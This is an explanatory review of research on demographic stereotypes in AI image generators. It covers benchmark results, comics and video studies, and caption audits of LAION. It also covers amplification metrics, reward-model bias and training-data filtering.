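The researchers generated three pictures per prompt with Qwen-Image, an open model from Alibaba. A vision-language model, which was not given the prompt, classified each picture as showing the stereotype, the opposite, or neither. For the neutral prompts, 52% of the pictures showed the stereotype and 5% the opposite.

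Dai and colleagues selected the scenes for bias, so the 52% isn't a general rate of stereotyping. About a third of all the candidate scenes leaned towards the stereotype. Those candidates came from lists of known stereotypes, so the rate for everyday prompts could be even lower.

The requests give the more interesting result. Dai and colleagues sorted the scenes by how many of the three neutral pictures showed the stereotype:

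| Neutral pictures with the stereotype | Scenes | Stereotype request succeeds | Anti-stereotype request succeeds | Anti-stereotype request produces the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 667 | 37.7% | 38.9% | 2.8% |
| One or two | 398 | 80.9% | 53.3% | 12.4% |
| All three | 765 | 97.3% | 53.5% | 31.0% |

The gap in the last row, 97% against 54%, is large partly because the higher figure is almost guaranteed. A model that already draws a man for "a mover helping with relocation" can hardly fail when the user asks for a man. Anti-stereotype requests succeed more often in scenes with a strong default than in scenes without one, many of which involve attributes that are hard to see in any picture. But a strong default changes how these requests fail, and 31% of the pictures for them show the attribute that the user asked the model to replace. When the researchers asked for "a woman mover",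 Qwen-Image drew a man every time.

The pattern held with new random seeds and with GPT-5.4 as the judge. It was stronger in Stable Diffusion 3, where anti-stereotype requests for scenes with a strong default succeeded 37.8% of the time and produced the stereotype 47.6% of the time. Dai and colleagues point out that this is a correlation. Some opposites are harder to draw, such as the "dumb chess player" in one prompt.

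One audit of Stable Diffusion 3 tested whether bias in images from the usual template, "a photo of a [subject]", predicts bias when the subject is placed in a scene. It did not, as the direction of the bias often changed with the setting across the 246 subjects tested. An audit based on portraits can therefore miss a stereotype that appears when the same person is shown doing something.

#### Scores for the closed models

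Dai and colleagues ran only the neutral prompts on two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. A vision-language model scored each picture from 0 (no stereotype) to 5 (extremely stereotypical) and checked whether the picture matched the prompt.

| Model | Average stereotype score | Matches the prompt | Pictures returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 3.49 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
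| Qwen-Image | 3.39 | 87.5% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 3.22 | 77.9% | 100% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 3.16 | 98.2% | 78.8% |

GPT Image 2 was the best at drawing what the prompt described and had the highest stereotype score, even though the researchers had picked scenes in which Qwen-Image leaned toward stereotypes. A third judge, InternVL3, gave scores about half as high but ranked the same two models highest. Models from different companies evidently share many of these defaults.

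Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 44.0% of the race prompts, 29.9% of the religion prompts and 19.0% of the profession prompts. GPT Image 2 failed to return a picture only 18 times. Some of the refused prompts mentioned a group, such as "Persian people described in terms of their social and cultural outlook", but another was "A bartender being described after taking a customer's order". Refusing the prompts most likely to produce stereotypes would improve a model's average. Refusals can't fully explain Nano Banana 2's score, because it also scored lowest, at 2.87, on a sample of 297 scenes for which all four models returned at least one picture. However, InternVL3 scored Stable Diffusion 3 lower than Nano Banana 2 on the same scenes.

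#### Rewriting and steering

The same study tested two ways of weakening Qwen-Image's defaults without retraining it. In prompt rewriting, a language model rewords the neutral prompt to make the picture less stereotypical. Steering changes the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the model. If $e$ is that list for the neutral prompt, $e_s$ the list for a text with the stereotype and $e_a$ the list for one with its opposite, the image network receives

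$$e' = e + 2\,(e_a - e_s)$$

For the mover, this pushes the prompt away from "a man mover" and towards "a woman mover".

A repair can lower the stereotype score by drawing some other scene entirely, so the researchers combined the stereotype score $b$ with $Y$, which is 1 if the picture still matches the original prompt and 0 if it doesn't:

$$S = 100 \times \text{average of } Y\left(1 - \frac{b}{5}\right)$$

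Unmodified, Qwen-Image scored 27.4. The change depended almost entirely on what the method knew about the stereotype:

| Information supplied | Rewriting | Best steering method |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.8 | not tested |
| The most similar entry in the collection | +2.9 | +1.8 |
| The most similar entry from a different prompt | −1.2 | −1.7 |
| The prompt's own entry | +8.6 | +9.5 |

When the rewriter was told only to avoid stereotypes, it described the mover's work clothes and didn't specify a gender. When it was given the right entry from the collection, it added "regardless of gender". Searching the collection found the right entry for 40% of the prompts. In one failure, the stereotype for an army commander was "intimidating", but the nearest entry from another prompt was about being smartly dressed. A developer would need to know the stereotype in advance, which is least likely for biases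 nobody has listed.

Even the gains in the last row are uncertain, because Qwen3-VL both wrote the rewrites and scored the results. When InternVL3 rescored 297 scenes, the stereotype scores still fell, but no method improved the combined score significantly. InternVL3 is the weaker judge, however, with scores that correlate at 0.46 with human ratings, against 0.76 for Qwen3-VL. The best version of steering also reduced the share of pictures that matched the prompt from 87.5% to 67.5%. Finally, the stereotype score doesn't measure how close the results are to a target distribution. Any picture that contradicts the stereotype gets 0, the best score, so a repair that turned every mover into a woman would score perfectly.

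### Nurses and mechanics off duty

*ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the setting in a prompt affects how image generators stereotype 92 occupations. If a model links nursing with women only because hospital photos show women, for example, the link should weaken when the prompt places the nurse elsewhere. The researchers prompted four open models for each occupation with no setting, a fitting setting and an unrelated one, such as a doctor exercising in a park. They then used a vision-language model to label 30 kinds of detail in the 66,240 resulting images, from gender and clothing to camera angle.

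Gender barely changed between settings. All four models drew nurses as women in 99% of pictures, and the share varied by at most five percentage points. Women make up only 87.3% of registered nurses in the US. Dancers were women in 98% to 100% of pictures, and mechanics were men in 94% to 100%. Bakers appeared with aprons about equally often in all three conditions. The authors chose these examples to illustrate persistence, so they don't represent the average of the 96,310 associations in the data.

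The study's main finding, that unrelated settings make the details more concentrated, holds only when all occupations are pooled. Kolli and colleagues measure concentration as one minus the normalised entropy, so 1 means that every picture has the same label. Pooled concentration rose from 0.452 without a setting to 0.499 in unrelated settings. Calculated for each occupation separately and then averaged, it fell from 0.724 to 0.694. Unrelated settings, such as a beach for a baker, thus make pictures of different occupations more like one another, rather than making each occupation more stereotyped.

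### Who gets hurt and who helps

In *EmergencyBias*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had seven image generators draw six emergencies, including a drowning, a fire and a fall on a subway platform, as well as matching scenes without an emergency. Three language models labelled the person in danger and the nearest bystander, and their majority label agreed with human labels on behaviour 88% of the time.

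When the prompt did not describe anyone, men were 86% of the people in danger and 69% of the nearest bystanders. Older people were 8% of those in danger and 3% of the bystanders, and people with dark skin were less than 7% of either group. The average deviation from equal shares was 22.1 points in the emergencies and 13.8 in the matching calm scenes, so the danger increased the skew. Tang and colleagues compared the pictures only with equal shares, so their figures can't show whether the pictures exaggerate the share of men among real accident victims.

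They then specified the bystander's gender, age or skin tone and counted how often that person helped. Male bystanders helped in 61.5% of pictures and female ones in 55.6%. The widest difference was in physical intervention, such as reaching for the victim. Bystanders with dark skin helped slightly more often than those with light skin, 66.9% against 62.8%. (The text of the paper names middle-aged people as the likeliest helpers, but its own figures put older people ahead, at 64.9% against 61.6%.)

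Models vary widely around the average. The published gender score for ByteDance's Seedream 5 implies that one gender helped about 2.6 times as often as the other, while the same calculation for GPT Image 1.5 gives 1.08. Balancing the number of men and women in Seedream's pictures would not have removed this gap.

### Photos, storyboards and comics

*Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, August 2026) compared single photos with storyboards and four-panel comics. Each of its 140 prompts, half in English and half in Korean, describes two people but doesn't say which of them has a certain trait. For example, one prompt describes a truck driver and an optometrist, one of whom is incompetent. The researchers labelled a picture as biased if it gave the trait to the person the stereotype would suggest, counter-biased if it gave it to the other person,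 and neutral if it was unclear who had the trait.

Four commercial models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, produced biased images for 25.9% of photos, about 36% of storyboards and about 44% of comics. The rate was 7.2 percentage points higher for Korean prompts than for English ones.

Comics, however, leave less room for ambiguity. Averaged over the four models and both languages, the neutral share fell from about 62% for photos to 18% for comics, which implies that the counter-biased share also rose, from about 12% to 37%. Among non-neutral pictures, about 69% of photos and 54% of comics matched the stereotype. Readers would therefore see more stereotypes in the comics, but the split between stereotyped and counter-biased pictures was more even than in the photos. An audit that published only the biased share would miss that difference in the split.

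The storylines also contained biases that the labels didn't capture. The truck driver looked confused or incompetent when he failed to help someone, while the optometrist was described as busy when he failed. In a small follow-up with 24 videos, Google's Veo 3.1 added canned laughter after the truck driver's failure. Some comics seemed designed to avoid offence, with a caption contradicting the stereotype or a quarrel between Christian and Buddhist neighbours that ended in reconciliation, but the pictures could still show the characters in stereotypical ways.

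Two open models, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion XL, gave neutral results 93.6% of the time because they mostly failed to draw the people and events in the prompt, not because they were fairer.

### Portrayals that a head count misses

#### Nationality and place

The Korean prompts in the comics study often produced Western people and backgrounds, or East Asian scenes with traditional costumes and buildings. Speech bubbles mixed Korean with Japanese or Chinese. Several models generated images of a North Korean defector in worn-out or military-looking clothes. Counting how many characters looked Korean would have classed some of these pictures as successes.

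The language of the prompt can also change who appears in the images. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) asked five models for images of 151 occupations in English and German. Stable Diffusion 3 drew white faces 67.7% of the time when prompted in English and 96.7% when prompted in German.

#### Disability

Park, Min and colleagues found that models used props to make disabilities visible. In the images, autistic people wore headphones, and a person with a mental illness had purple hair. One storyboard about mental illness included a close-up of drinks that looked alcoholic, and a comic named the illness in its text.

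One prompt asked which of two people, a blind person or a female nurse, relied on others. In the videos, the blind person needed help to make coffee, cook or walk down the street, which many blind people do alone. The blind person also nearly always had sunglasses and a white cane. The nurse was emotionally vulnerable or leaned on a man. Choosing the nurse counts as counter-biased for disability, but the video can still contain a stereotype about women.

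#### Sexualised women

The clearest finding comes from an older model, Stable Diffusion. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* reports that Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) found the model sexualised women from non-Western regions and made them look alike. Its images of an unspecified "person" most resembled a light-skinned Western man. Showing equal numbers of men and women would not fix how the women are portrayed. Ding and colleagues also found sexualised costumes among the nurse pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data.

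#### Poverty

*Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) notes that Bianchi and colleagues found Stable Diffusion associated particular groups with malnourishment, poverty and subordination. A charity that names one of these groups in a prompt for a fundraising appeal could get a picture of hunger it didn't ask for. Newer tests have trouble measuring these associations. IMPLICIT-Bench includes "Eritrean people in a simple economic portrait", with "impoverished" as the stereotype, but socioeconomic status is one of the attributes its judges could seldom recognise.

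#### Caste and colourism

Nano Banana 2 refused all three attempts at an IMPLICIT-Bench prompt about Brahmins, traditionally the highest-ranked group in the Hindu caste system. The refusals prevented stereotyped pictures, but they also meant there were no images to audit.

There is more evidence on colourism, the preference for lighter skin. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* cites a 2023 test by Wang and colleagues in which Stable Diffusion associated lighter skin with positive concepts. GPT Image 1.5 drew nobody with very dark skin in 1,600 pictures, which also favours light skin but is a different fault because it concerns who appears.

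### Where newer models have improved

Image generators have improved most clearly at following prompts. GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 matched the requested scene in at least 98% of the IMPLICIT-Bench pictures they returned, compared with 78% for Stable Diffusion 3. This should help users who state what they want, though Dai and colleagues didn't test the two commercial models on anti-stereotype requests.

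Progress on gender defaults is uneven. Luo and colleagues found that open models newer than Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced a fairly balanced mix of men and women across their prompts. Klassert and colleagues compared their results with an earlier study of occupations and found almost no change between model generations. On a measure where 0 means an even split, DALL-E 3 scored 0.195, compared with 0.198 for DALL-E 2. Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.381, slightly worse than its predecessor's 0.362. The two studies used different prompts, so small changes mean little, but a large improvement should have been visible. Four of the five models showed a smaller share of men among technical workers than German employment figures do, so a skew towards men doesn't always exaggerate the real workforce. Gemini defaults to women, and this skew is even stronger than the older male skew it replaced.

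Racial representation has improved least. Luo and colleagues found that, for "an attractive person", Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew white people 79% of the time. The figure was 95% for its successor, Stable Diffusion XL, and 100% for another newer model, PixArt-Σ. At least 99% of the people were young in every model they listed. DALL-E 3 was the main exception in Klassert and colleagues' test. For English prompts, 43% of its faces were white, compared with 68% to 91% for the other models. Its prompt rewriting may be part of the reason.

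Commercial models did somewhat better than open ones in the emergency scenes. Gemini 3.1 Flash Image had the lowest overall skew, 17.6 points, and the two open models had the highest, at about 37. But a company's own results may not carry over to other prompts. OpenAI reported that 67% of the individuals GPT-4o drew were white, while the outside audit of GPT Image 1.5, a later OpenAI model, found 96.9%. The two tests used different prompts and labelling software, so they don't show that OpenAI's models got worse.

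## Tracing the bias to the captions

An audit of generated pictures can measure a default but can't show its source. To find the source, researchers compare the pictures a model generates for a word with the training pictures whose captions contain that word.

### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

LAION's files list image URLs and captions, but not who is in the images. In October 2025, Girrbach and colleagues published gender and race labels for the nearly 200 million people they had found in LAION-400M. They used a copy downloaded in September 2022, which held 90.7% of the original image-caption pairs because some links no longer worked.

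Detection software drew a box around each person. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because software and people no longer agreed reliably about gender below that size. One person then checked 200 pictures. The boxes were right in 82.5% of them, 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and in 7.5% the software had missed somebody.

For gender, three vision-language models sorted a sample of 3 million boxes into female, male, mixed and unclear. The researchers picked 100,000 boxes that all three models labelled the same way, though for some of the rare "mixed" boxes they accepted agreement between two. They trained a smaller classifier on most of these boxes, then ran it on every box in the full dataset. The classifier matched the models' shared label for 97.2% of the boxes held back for testing. That figure overstates its accuracy, because boxes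 on which three models agree are easier to classify. The classifier scored 95% and 90% on two other collections that people had labelled.

Race was harder to classify. The researchers used the same method with seven groups, then had two people label 648 of the pictures. The two people agreed with each other at 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, and with the classifier at 0.64 on average. The classifier therefore agrees with a person about as well as a second person would, but people often disagree about who looks white, Latino or Middle Eastern.

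About 42% of the people in LAION-400M are men and 35% are women, with the rest unclear or mixed. White people make up about 28%, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next-largest group. The classifier couldn't assign a race to more than half of the people.

Men thus make up about 55% of the people whose gender is clear. An imbalance of that size can't explain why a model draws nine male engineers out of ten. The output for a particular prompt depends more on who appears in the images whose captions use the same words. Only 17% of the images show men and women together. Most of the others with an identifiable gender show only men or only women, so every word in their captions is paired with a single gender.

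### Who appears beside crime words

Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for 63 crime-related words, such as "thief", "terrorist", "arrest" and "prosecution". They left out pictures with mixed or unclear identities and compared each group's share of the remaining pictures with its overall share of the collection.

| Group | Change in share beside crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern people | +206% |
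| Black people | +51% |
| Southeast Asian people | +20% |
| Latino people | +19% |
| South Asian people | +13% |
| White people | −22% |
| East Asian people | −22% |

These are relative changes, so +206% means the share of Middle Eastern people was about three times its usual size. The tone of the captions followed a similar pattern. Excluding captions that sentiment software scored as neutral, 33% of captions for pictures of men were negative, compared with 21% for women. The figure for Middle Eastern people was 40%, the highest of any group.

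The search matched words without checking whom they described. A caption containing "arrest" may belong to a picture of the suspect, a police officer or the victim, and the list includes "battery", which can also mean a phone part. So the figures don't show how often captions call Middle Eastern people criminals. But an image generator learns from the same loose pairings of words and images, so they are the right thing to measure when explaining its defaults.

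The researchers also looked for topics in a vision-language model's descriptions of the people. Weapons and the military were among the topics most closely tied to Middle Eastern men, and poverty and hunger were among those most closely tied to Black women. White women's topics included pregnancy and flowers. Some of these associations could come from the vision-language model itself.

Such patterns matter because a group can be common in a dataset and still appear mostly in stereotyped settings. Luo and colleagues argue that if a model under-represented a group only because its training data had too few examples, it should do so whatever the prompt. In their tests of generated pictures, every model's skews instead varied with context in ways that fitted stereotypes. They conclude that the training data contains social stereotypes as well as unequal numbers of each group.

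### Hateful captions

*Multimodal datasets* (2021), an early audit of LAION-400M, describes web alt-text as often uninformative, stereotyped or insulting. It cites research finding that even reputable, busy websites provided alt-text for only about half of their images.

*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a larger collection has proportionally more hateful text. It compared 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M with 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. Software estimated the probability that each caption was hateful, aggressive or aimed at a particular group, and a caption failed if any of the three probabilities exceeded 0.5. The failure rate was 0.298% in the smaller collection and 0.344% in the larger one.

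The paper describes this as an increase of nearly 12%. That figure is deliberately cautious, because it compares the top of the smaller collection's confidence interval with the bottom of the larger one's. Comparing the two estimates directly gives about 15%. In absolute terms, the rate rose by less than one caption in 2,000, though 0.344% of 2.32 billion captions is still about 8 million.

The difference is statistically solid, but dataset size may not have caused it. Birhane and colleagues suggest that LAION may have drawn on worse parts of the web for the larger collection, and note that it also relaxed its CLIP threshold. The software also has limits. It gave a 0.90 probability of hate to a caption that reads like a partisan headline about government spending and illegal immigrants, and nobody had tested how well it handles different varieties of English.

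LAION's safety filter misses many of these captions because it checks only the image. Among the pairs it rated safe, about 0.24% of the captions scored as probably hateful. Some described sexual violence against women but were paired with an inoffensive photo.

Hateful captions can do disproportionate harm if a user's prompt resembles them. But at three in a thousand, they can't explain defaults such as depicting engineers as men. A large number of accurate captions on photos of male engineers is enough to produce that default.

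### From the captions to the pictures

To test whether associations in the data carry over into a model, Girrbach and colleagues compared the two word by word.

1. They took 3,710 words from two published lists, most of them words for people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". They kept the words that appeared at least 100 times in LAION-400M.
2. For each word, they found the captions that contain it and kept the pictures showing only women or only men. The share of these pictures that show women is $x$.
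3. They had Stable Diffusion draw "A picture of a [word]" until they had 100 pictures of exactly one person with a recognisable gender, or had made 500 attempts. The share of women among the usable pictures is $y$.
4. They plotted $y$ against $x$, with one point per word, and fitted a straight line, $\hat{y} = a + bx$.

The fit is summarised by $R^2$, where $\bar{y}$ is the average of all the $y$ values:

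$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

An $R^2$ of 0 means the line predicts the generated pictures no better than the overall average, and 1 means it predicts every word perfectly. For the words taken from Guilbeault and colleagues' study of Google Images, $R^2$ was 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. The counts of men and women beside a word in the data therefore account for nearly two-thirds of the variation between words in the generated pictures. Curved lines improved the fit by only one to three percentage points.

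$R^2$ measures how predictable the skew is, so the 64% is not the share of the bias that the data causes. A model can make every skew worse and still be predictable. Suppose it doubled each word's distance from an even split, so that 40% women in the data became 30% in the pictures and 30% became 10%. All the points would lie on a line, and $R^2$ would be 1.

The result is also a correlation, since nobody changed the captions and retrained the model. Both versions of Stable Diffusion learned from parts of LAION-5B, which the researchers didn't label but expected to resemble LAION-400M. Most large collections of web photos probably show more male than female engineers, so LAION-400M might predict the defaults of a model trained on another collection nearly as well. The researchers partly addressed the mismatch between datasets by running a similar test on CLIP models trained on LAION-400M.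 For one of these models, $R^2$ was between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on which photos they used to probe it.

The test was inconclusive for race because too few of the words appeared often enough beside people who weren't white. An auditor can cite the study as good evidence that gender defaults follow the training data, but it has no comparable figure for racial defaults.

### Does the model make the skew worse?

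Seshadri and colleagues asked whether Stable Diffusion merely repeats the skew in its training data or adds to it. They tested versions 1.4 and 1.5, which are long out of date, but anyone who compares a model with its training data still faces the problem they found.

They define amplification for an occupation as

$$A = \lvert G - 50 \rvert - \lvert T - 50 \rvert$$

where $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and $T$ the percentage in the training pictures. $A$ is positive if the generated pictures are further from an even split. In the paper's opening example, women are 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% of those the model draws. That gives $\lvert 10 - 50 \rvert - \lvert 25 - 50 \rvert = 40 - 25$, or 15 points of amplification.

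The 25% figure combines pictures with two kinds of caption. Women appeared in 40% of the pictures whose captions gave the engineer's gender, but in only 10% of the rest. The prompt "A photo of the face of an engineer" gives no gender, so the fair comparison is with the second group, for which $A = 40 - 40 = 0$.

#### Why the unmarked word loses its women

Captions mention gender more often when it is unexpected. An explicit gender word, pronoun or first name appeared in 68% of the captions for female mechanics but in 30% of those for male ones. Women made up 17.6% of the mechanics in the researchers' sample, so we can estimate the share of women among mechanics whose captions gave no such indication of gender.

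Of 1,000 mechanics, 176 would be women and 824 men. Removing the captions that give a gender leaves about 56 women and 577 men, so women make up only 9% of the mechanics whose captions don't mention gender. Uneven labelling alone halves women's share in this example, even if every caption is accurate.

Mechanics are an extreme case of a general pattern. Nearly 60% of the captions in the study contained gender information, and captions used female markers less often in occupations whose pictures showed more women (a correlation of −0.46 across the 62 occupations). The software guessed gender from first names and probably did worse with non-Western ones, so some captions it counted as unmarked may indicate gender.

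#### Matching the captions to the prompt

Captions differ from prompts in more than their use of gender words. A caption containing "teacher" may describe a percussion teacher or a yoga pose, while the test prompts are for plain portraits. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also used software that compares the meaning of sentences to select the 500 captions most similar to the prompt for each occupation. These included "Portrait of a smiling teacher in a classroom."

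The table gives the average amplification for Stable Diffusion 1.4, in percentage points. The last two columns show two of the four prompts.

| Training captions used for comparison | All four prompts | "A photo of the face of…" | "A portrait photo of…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | 12.57 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
| Those without gender information | 8.66 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
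| Most similar, without gender information | 4.35 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

About two-thirds of the apparent amplification disappears when the captions resemble the prompt. The remainder was statistically distinguishable from zero for the "portrait" and "at work" prompts, but not for the "face" prompt or one that asked for a smiling person.

The researchers then removed the mismatch altogether by using the training captions themselves as prompts and generating ten pictures for each. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points overall and 2.05 points for captions without gender information. When a caption did give a gender, the generated person matched the one in the training picture 98.4% of the time. Both averages are still statistically different from zero. The researchers acknowledge that they are also a lower bound, because users rarely type a sentence from the training data.

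#### How far the result goes

The engineer example is neater than the rest of the data. In the paper's full results, women make up 20.6% of the training pictures of engineers, but between 0% and 2.6% of the engineers drawn by version 1.4, depending on the prompt. Only version 1.5, with the "face" prompt, came close to 10%. Even measured against the 10% for unmarked captions, a model that draws 2.6% women amplifies the skew by 7.4 points.

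The averages also leave out occupations whose majority gender switched between the training pictures and the generated ones, because the paper's definition of amplification excludes them. Women were 65.2% of the supervisors in the training pictures but at most 18.3% of those in the pictures version 1.4 generated. Dentists and painters also switched from mostly women to mostly men under every prompt, while authors and assistants switched the other way. These are some of the largest differences between the training data and the generated pictures, and the paper has no explanation for them. A better-matched set of captions might remove some of the switches, but the 4.35 average doesn't measure that.

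Researchers still disagree about how to describe these findings. The 2026 survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* gives the engineer's 25% and 10% as an example of amplification, and Kim and colleagues cite the study when they write that models often exaggerate imbalances in their training data. Roos and colleagues interpret it more cautiously. They accept that some amplification remains, but warn that the term means little without a stated baseline, and that comparing a model's output with real-world employment figures can't show whether the model added to the skew in its data.

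The baseline affects which repair a developer should choose. If a model only reproduces the bias in images with unmarked captions, the developer can address it by changing the captions, but if the model exaggerates that bias, better captions will leave part of the problem in place. An auditor should therefore publish the comparisons with all captions and with matched captions, and list every occupation separately.

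### What the captions leave unexplained

#### Indirect associations

Girrbach and colleagues counted only people who appear directly beside a word. But "welder" could also become associated with men through "steel" and "factory", if those words often share captions with it and mostly accompany pictures of men. The researchers expect such indirect links to explain part of the remaining third of the variation, but leave measuring them to future work.

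There is some evidence that models are affected by which words appear together in captions. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) found that CLIP's accuracy with combinations of things depends heavily on how often their names appear together in the captions. LLaVA, which uses a CLIP-style encoder, tended to answer "yes" to questions about things that often occur together, regardless of the right answer. The study didn't test demographic bias.

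#### Guidance

A model's pictures also depend on the guidance scale, which has no counterpart in the captions. Kim and colleagues separate the two influences by splitting a group's total bias into two parts:

$$Q^w - T = \underbrace{(Q^w - Q^{\text{ref}})}_{\text{guidance bias}} + \underbrace{(Q^{\text{ref}} - T)}_{\text{model bias}}$$

Here $Q^w$ is the group's share at guidance scale $w$, $Q^{\text{ref}}$ is the share at a reference scale, and $T$ is the target. To trace a bias to the data, it is natural to use $w = 1$, where guidance has no effect, as the reference scale and the group's share of matched training pictures as the target. Suppose women are 30% of the matched training pictures, 28% of the pictures generated at $w = 1$ and 12% of those generated at the default setting. The total bias is then −18 points, of which guidance contributes −16. In FLUX.2, the share of women for an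 occupation varied by an average of 15.9 points over scales from 1 to 5, so guidance's contribution can be large.

Roos and colleagues came closest to a controlled experiment by training small models on data whose exact bias they knew. In one collection, of handwritten digits, each digit had its own background colour in 90% of the images and other colours in the rest. In another, of faces, age was correlated with gender. With weak guidance and few denoising steps, the models drew the usual combination less often than it occurred in the training data, but with strong guidance the same models drew it more often. Whether a trained model amplifies a bias can therefore depend on the settings used to generate images.

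#### The text encoder

Seshadri and colleagues say they can't separate LAION's contribution from that of Stable Diffusion's text encoder, which comes from CLIP and so reflects OpenAI's unreleased data.

The encoder is itself biased. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) used CLIP to score pictures of medical professionals. The men's pictures scored 0.02 higher than the women's for the prompt "doctor" and 0.061 lower for "nurse". *LightFair* (2025) measured bias in Stable Diffusion before and after the image network ran, and found that the encoder introduces a skew which the image network then increases. It also reduced the bias in the encoder, which made the pictures less biased. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows the effect of changing one component.

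*FAIRT2V* (2026), a study of video generators, goes further and calls the encoding of the prompt the primary source of demographic bias. It shows that CLIP's representations of 16 occupations cluster by gender even when the prompt is neutral, and that these clusters correlate with the people in the videos. This correlation doesn't rule out a large contribution from the video network, which presumably learned from footage with similar skews.

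CLIP also learned from captions, so bias traced to the encoder may still come from captions. But a developer who repaired every caption in LAION and kept the old encoder would still be using associations from OpenAI's data. In newer systems, the system prompt can add further bias, as Park and colleagues found.

#### Tuning for pictures that people like

After the main training, developers often tune a generator with a reward model, a program that scores pictures for quality or for how well they fit the prompt. Many reward models learn from people's choices between pictures. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores depend on who is in the picture.

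They began with pictures of people from different groups, made from prompts that mentioned no race or gender, such as "A photo of a doctor". They then adjusted the starting noise step by step to raise the reward model's score, leaving the prompt and the generator unchanged. With the reward model HPS, 89.2% of the pictures of non-white people ended up showing white people. The figure was 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. Pictures of white people nearly always continued to show white people. With ImageReward, more than 39% of the pictures of women also ended up showing men.

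A third reward model, PickScore, made the pictures more sexual. The share that a classifier flagged as not safe for work rose by an average of 19 percentage points for pictures of women and 7 for pictures of men.

Abdel Magid and colleagues also had the reward models score existing sets of pictures in which similar people differed mainly in race or gender. The models tended to score a face higher for an occupation if most US workers in it are of the same gender. But men still scored higher in a substantial number of mostly female occupations, and the opposite didn't happen in mostly male ones.

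These experiments show the direction in which the scores shift a generator's output, but not how much they have shifted the output of any released model. The experiments adjusted the noise for individual pictures rather than fine-tuning a generator, and developers can limit how strongly a reward model affects the result. The exact percentages are also uncertain because CLIP supplied the race and gender labels.

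Part of this bias may come from captions, because HPS and PickScore both started from CLIP. But the raters who choose between pictures also add their own preferences. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that individual raters favour attractive faces, and that several reward models trained on such choices, including PickScore and two versions of HPS, do too. ImageReward was less affected, possibly because its instructions to raters put the least weight on personal taste. Rewriting the captions wouldn't remove a preference that the raters introduced.

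## Filtering, rewriting and rebalancing the training data

The gender mix of the people pictured with a word in LAION predicts nearly two-thirds of the variation in Stable Diffusion's gender defaults, so a developer might hope to fix the defaults by changing the data. The developer can filter out some image-caption pairs, write new captions, or change how often each kind of picture appears in training. Filtering is the cheapest option, and developers already do it for other reasons. Recaptioning means having a vision-language model describe every picture. Rebalancing requires labels for the people shown, and sometimes new pictures as well. All of these changes take effect only after someone trains a model on the new data, which is usually the largest expense.

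### Filtering

A keyword filter drops every pair whose caption contains a listed word. It takes very little compute. In 2022, OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reported that counting words such as "parent" and "kid" in hundreds of millions of captions took a few minutes.

Keyword filters can remove the wrong images because a listed word can have several meanings. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, searched web captions for words that name groups of people, and had to set aside "white" and "black" because these words overwhelmingly described clothes. They also cite an audit showing that the blocklist for C4, a collection of web text for language models, was more likely to remove mentions of marginalised groups. A developer who blocks "lesbian" to keep out pornography would also lose wedding photos captioned with the word. Keyword filters also won't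 change defaults that come from accurate captions, such as how a model usually depicts an "engineer".

An image classifier judges the picture instead of the caption. To keep violent and sexual pictures out of DALL·E 2's training data, OpenAI defined each category, collected a few hundred examples and counterexamples, and trained a classifier on them. People then labelled the pictures it flagged and those that resembled examples it had missed, because these were the most likely to expose its mistakes. OpenAI set the final threshold to catch nearly all the violent and sexual pictures, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed pictures fit neither category.

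To see how this affected a model, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator. For the prompt "a ceo", the copy trained on all the data drew more men than women, and the copy trained on the filtered data drew almost only men. Filtering had also reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, but that of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers themselves may have been biased.

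For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. The company says this reduced the model's bias against generating images of women, but doesn't say by how much.

#### Whom the CLIP filter removes

A CLIP filter is supposed to remove only captions that don't match their pictures. Hong and colleagues tested whether it also changes who is in the data. They took 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, the DataComp research project's raw web collection, and kept the 30% with the highest CLIP scores, as DataComp's developers had done.

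Amazon's face-analysis software found exactly one face in about 11,000 of the 100,000 sampled pictures. These pictures showed 42.1% more men than women before filtering. Those that passed the filter showed 63.9% more, so women's share fell from about 41% to 38%. Above the age of 20, men were more common than women and more likely to pass the filter, while among children and teenagers the same was true of girls.

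Captions with words such as "gay" and "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity words. Pairs with English captions passed 48% of the time, compared with 30% for all pairs, and pairs from websites with non-Western country domains tended to pass less often than those from Western ones. But the filter didn't always favour the majority. Among faces grouped by their resemblance to photos of people who had reported their own race, the Black group passed most often and the Asian group least often, with the Latino and white groups in between.

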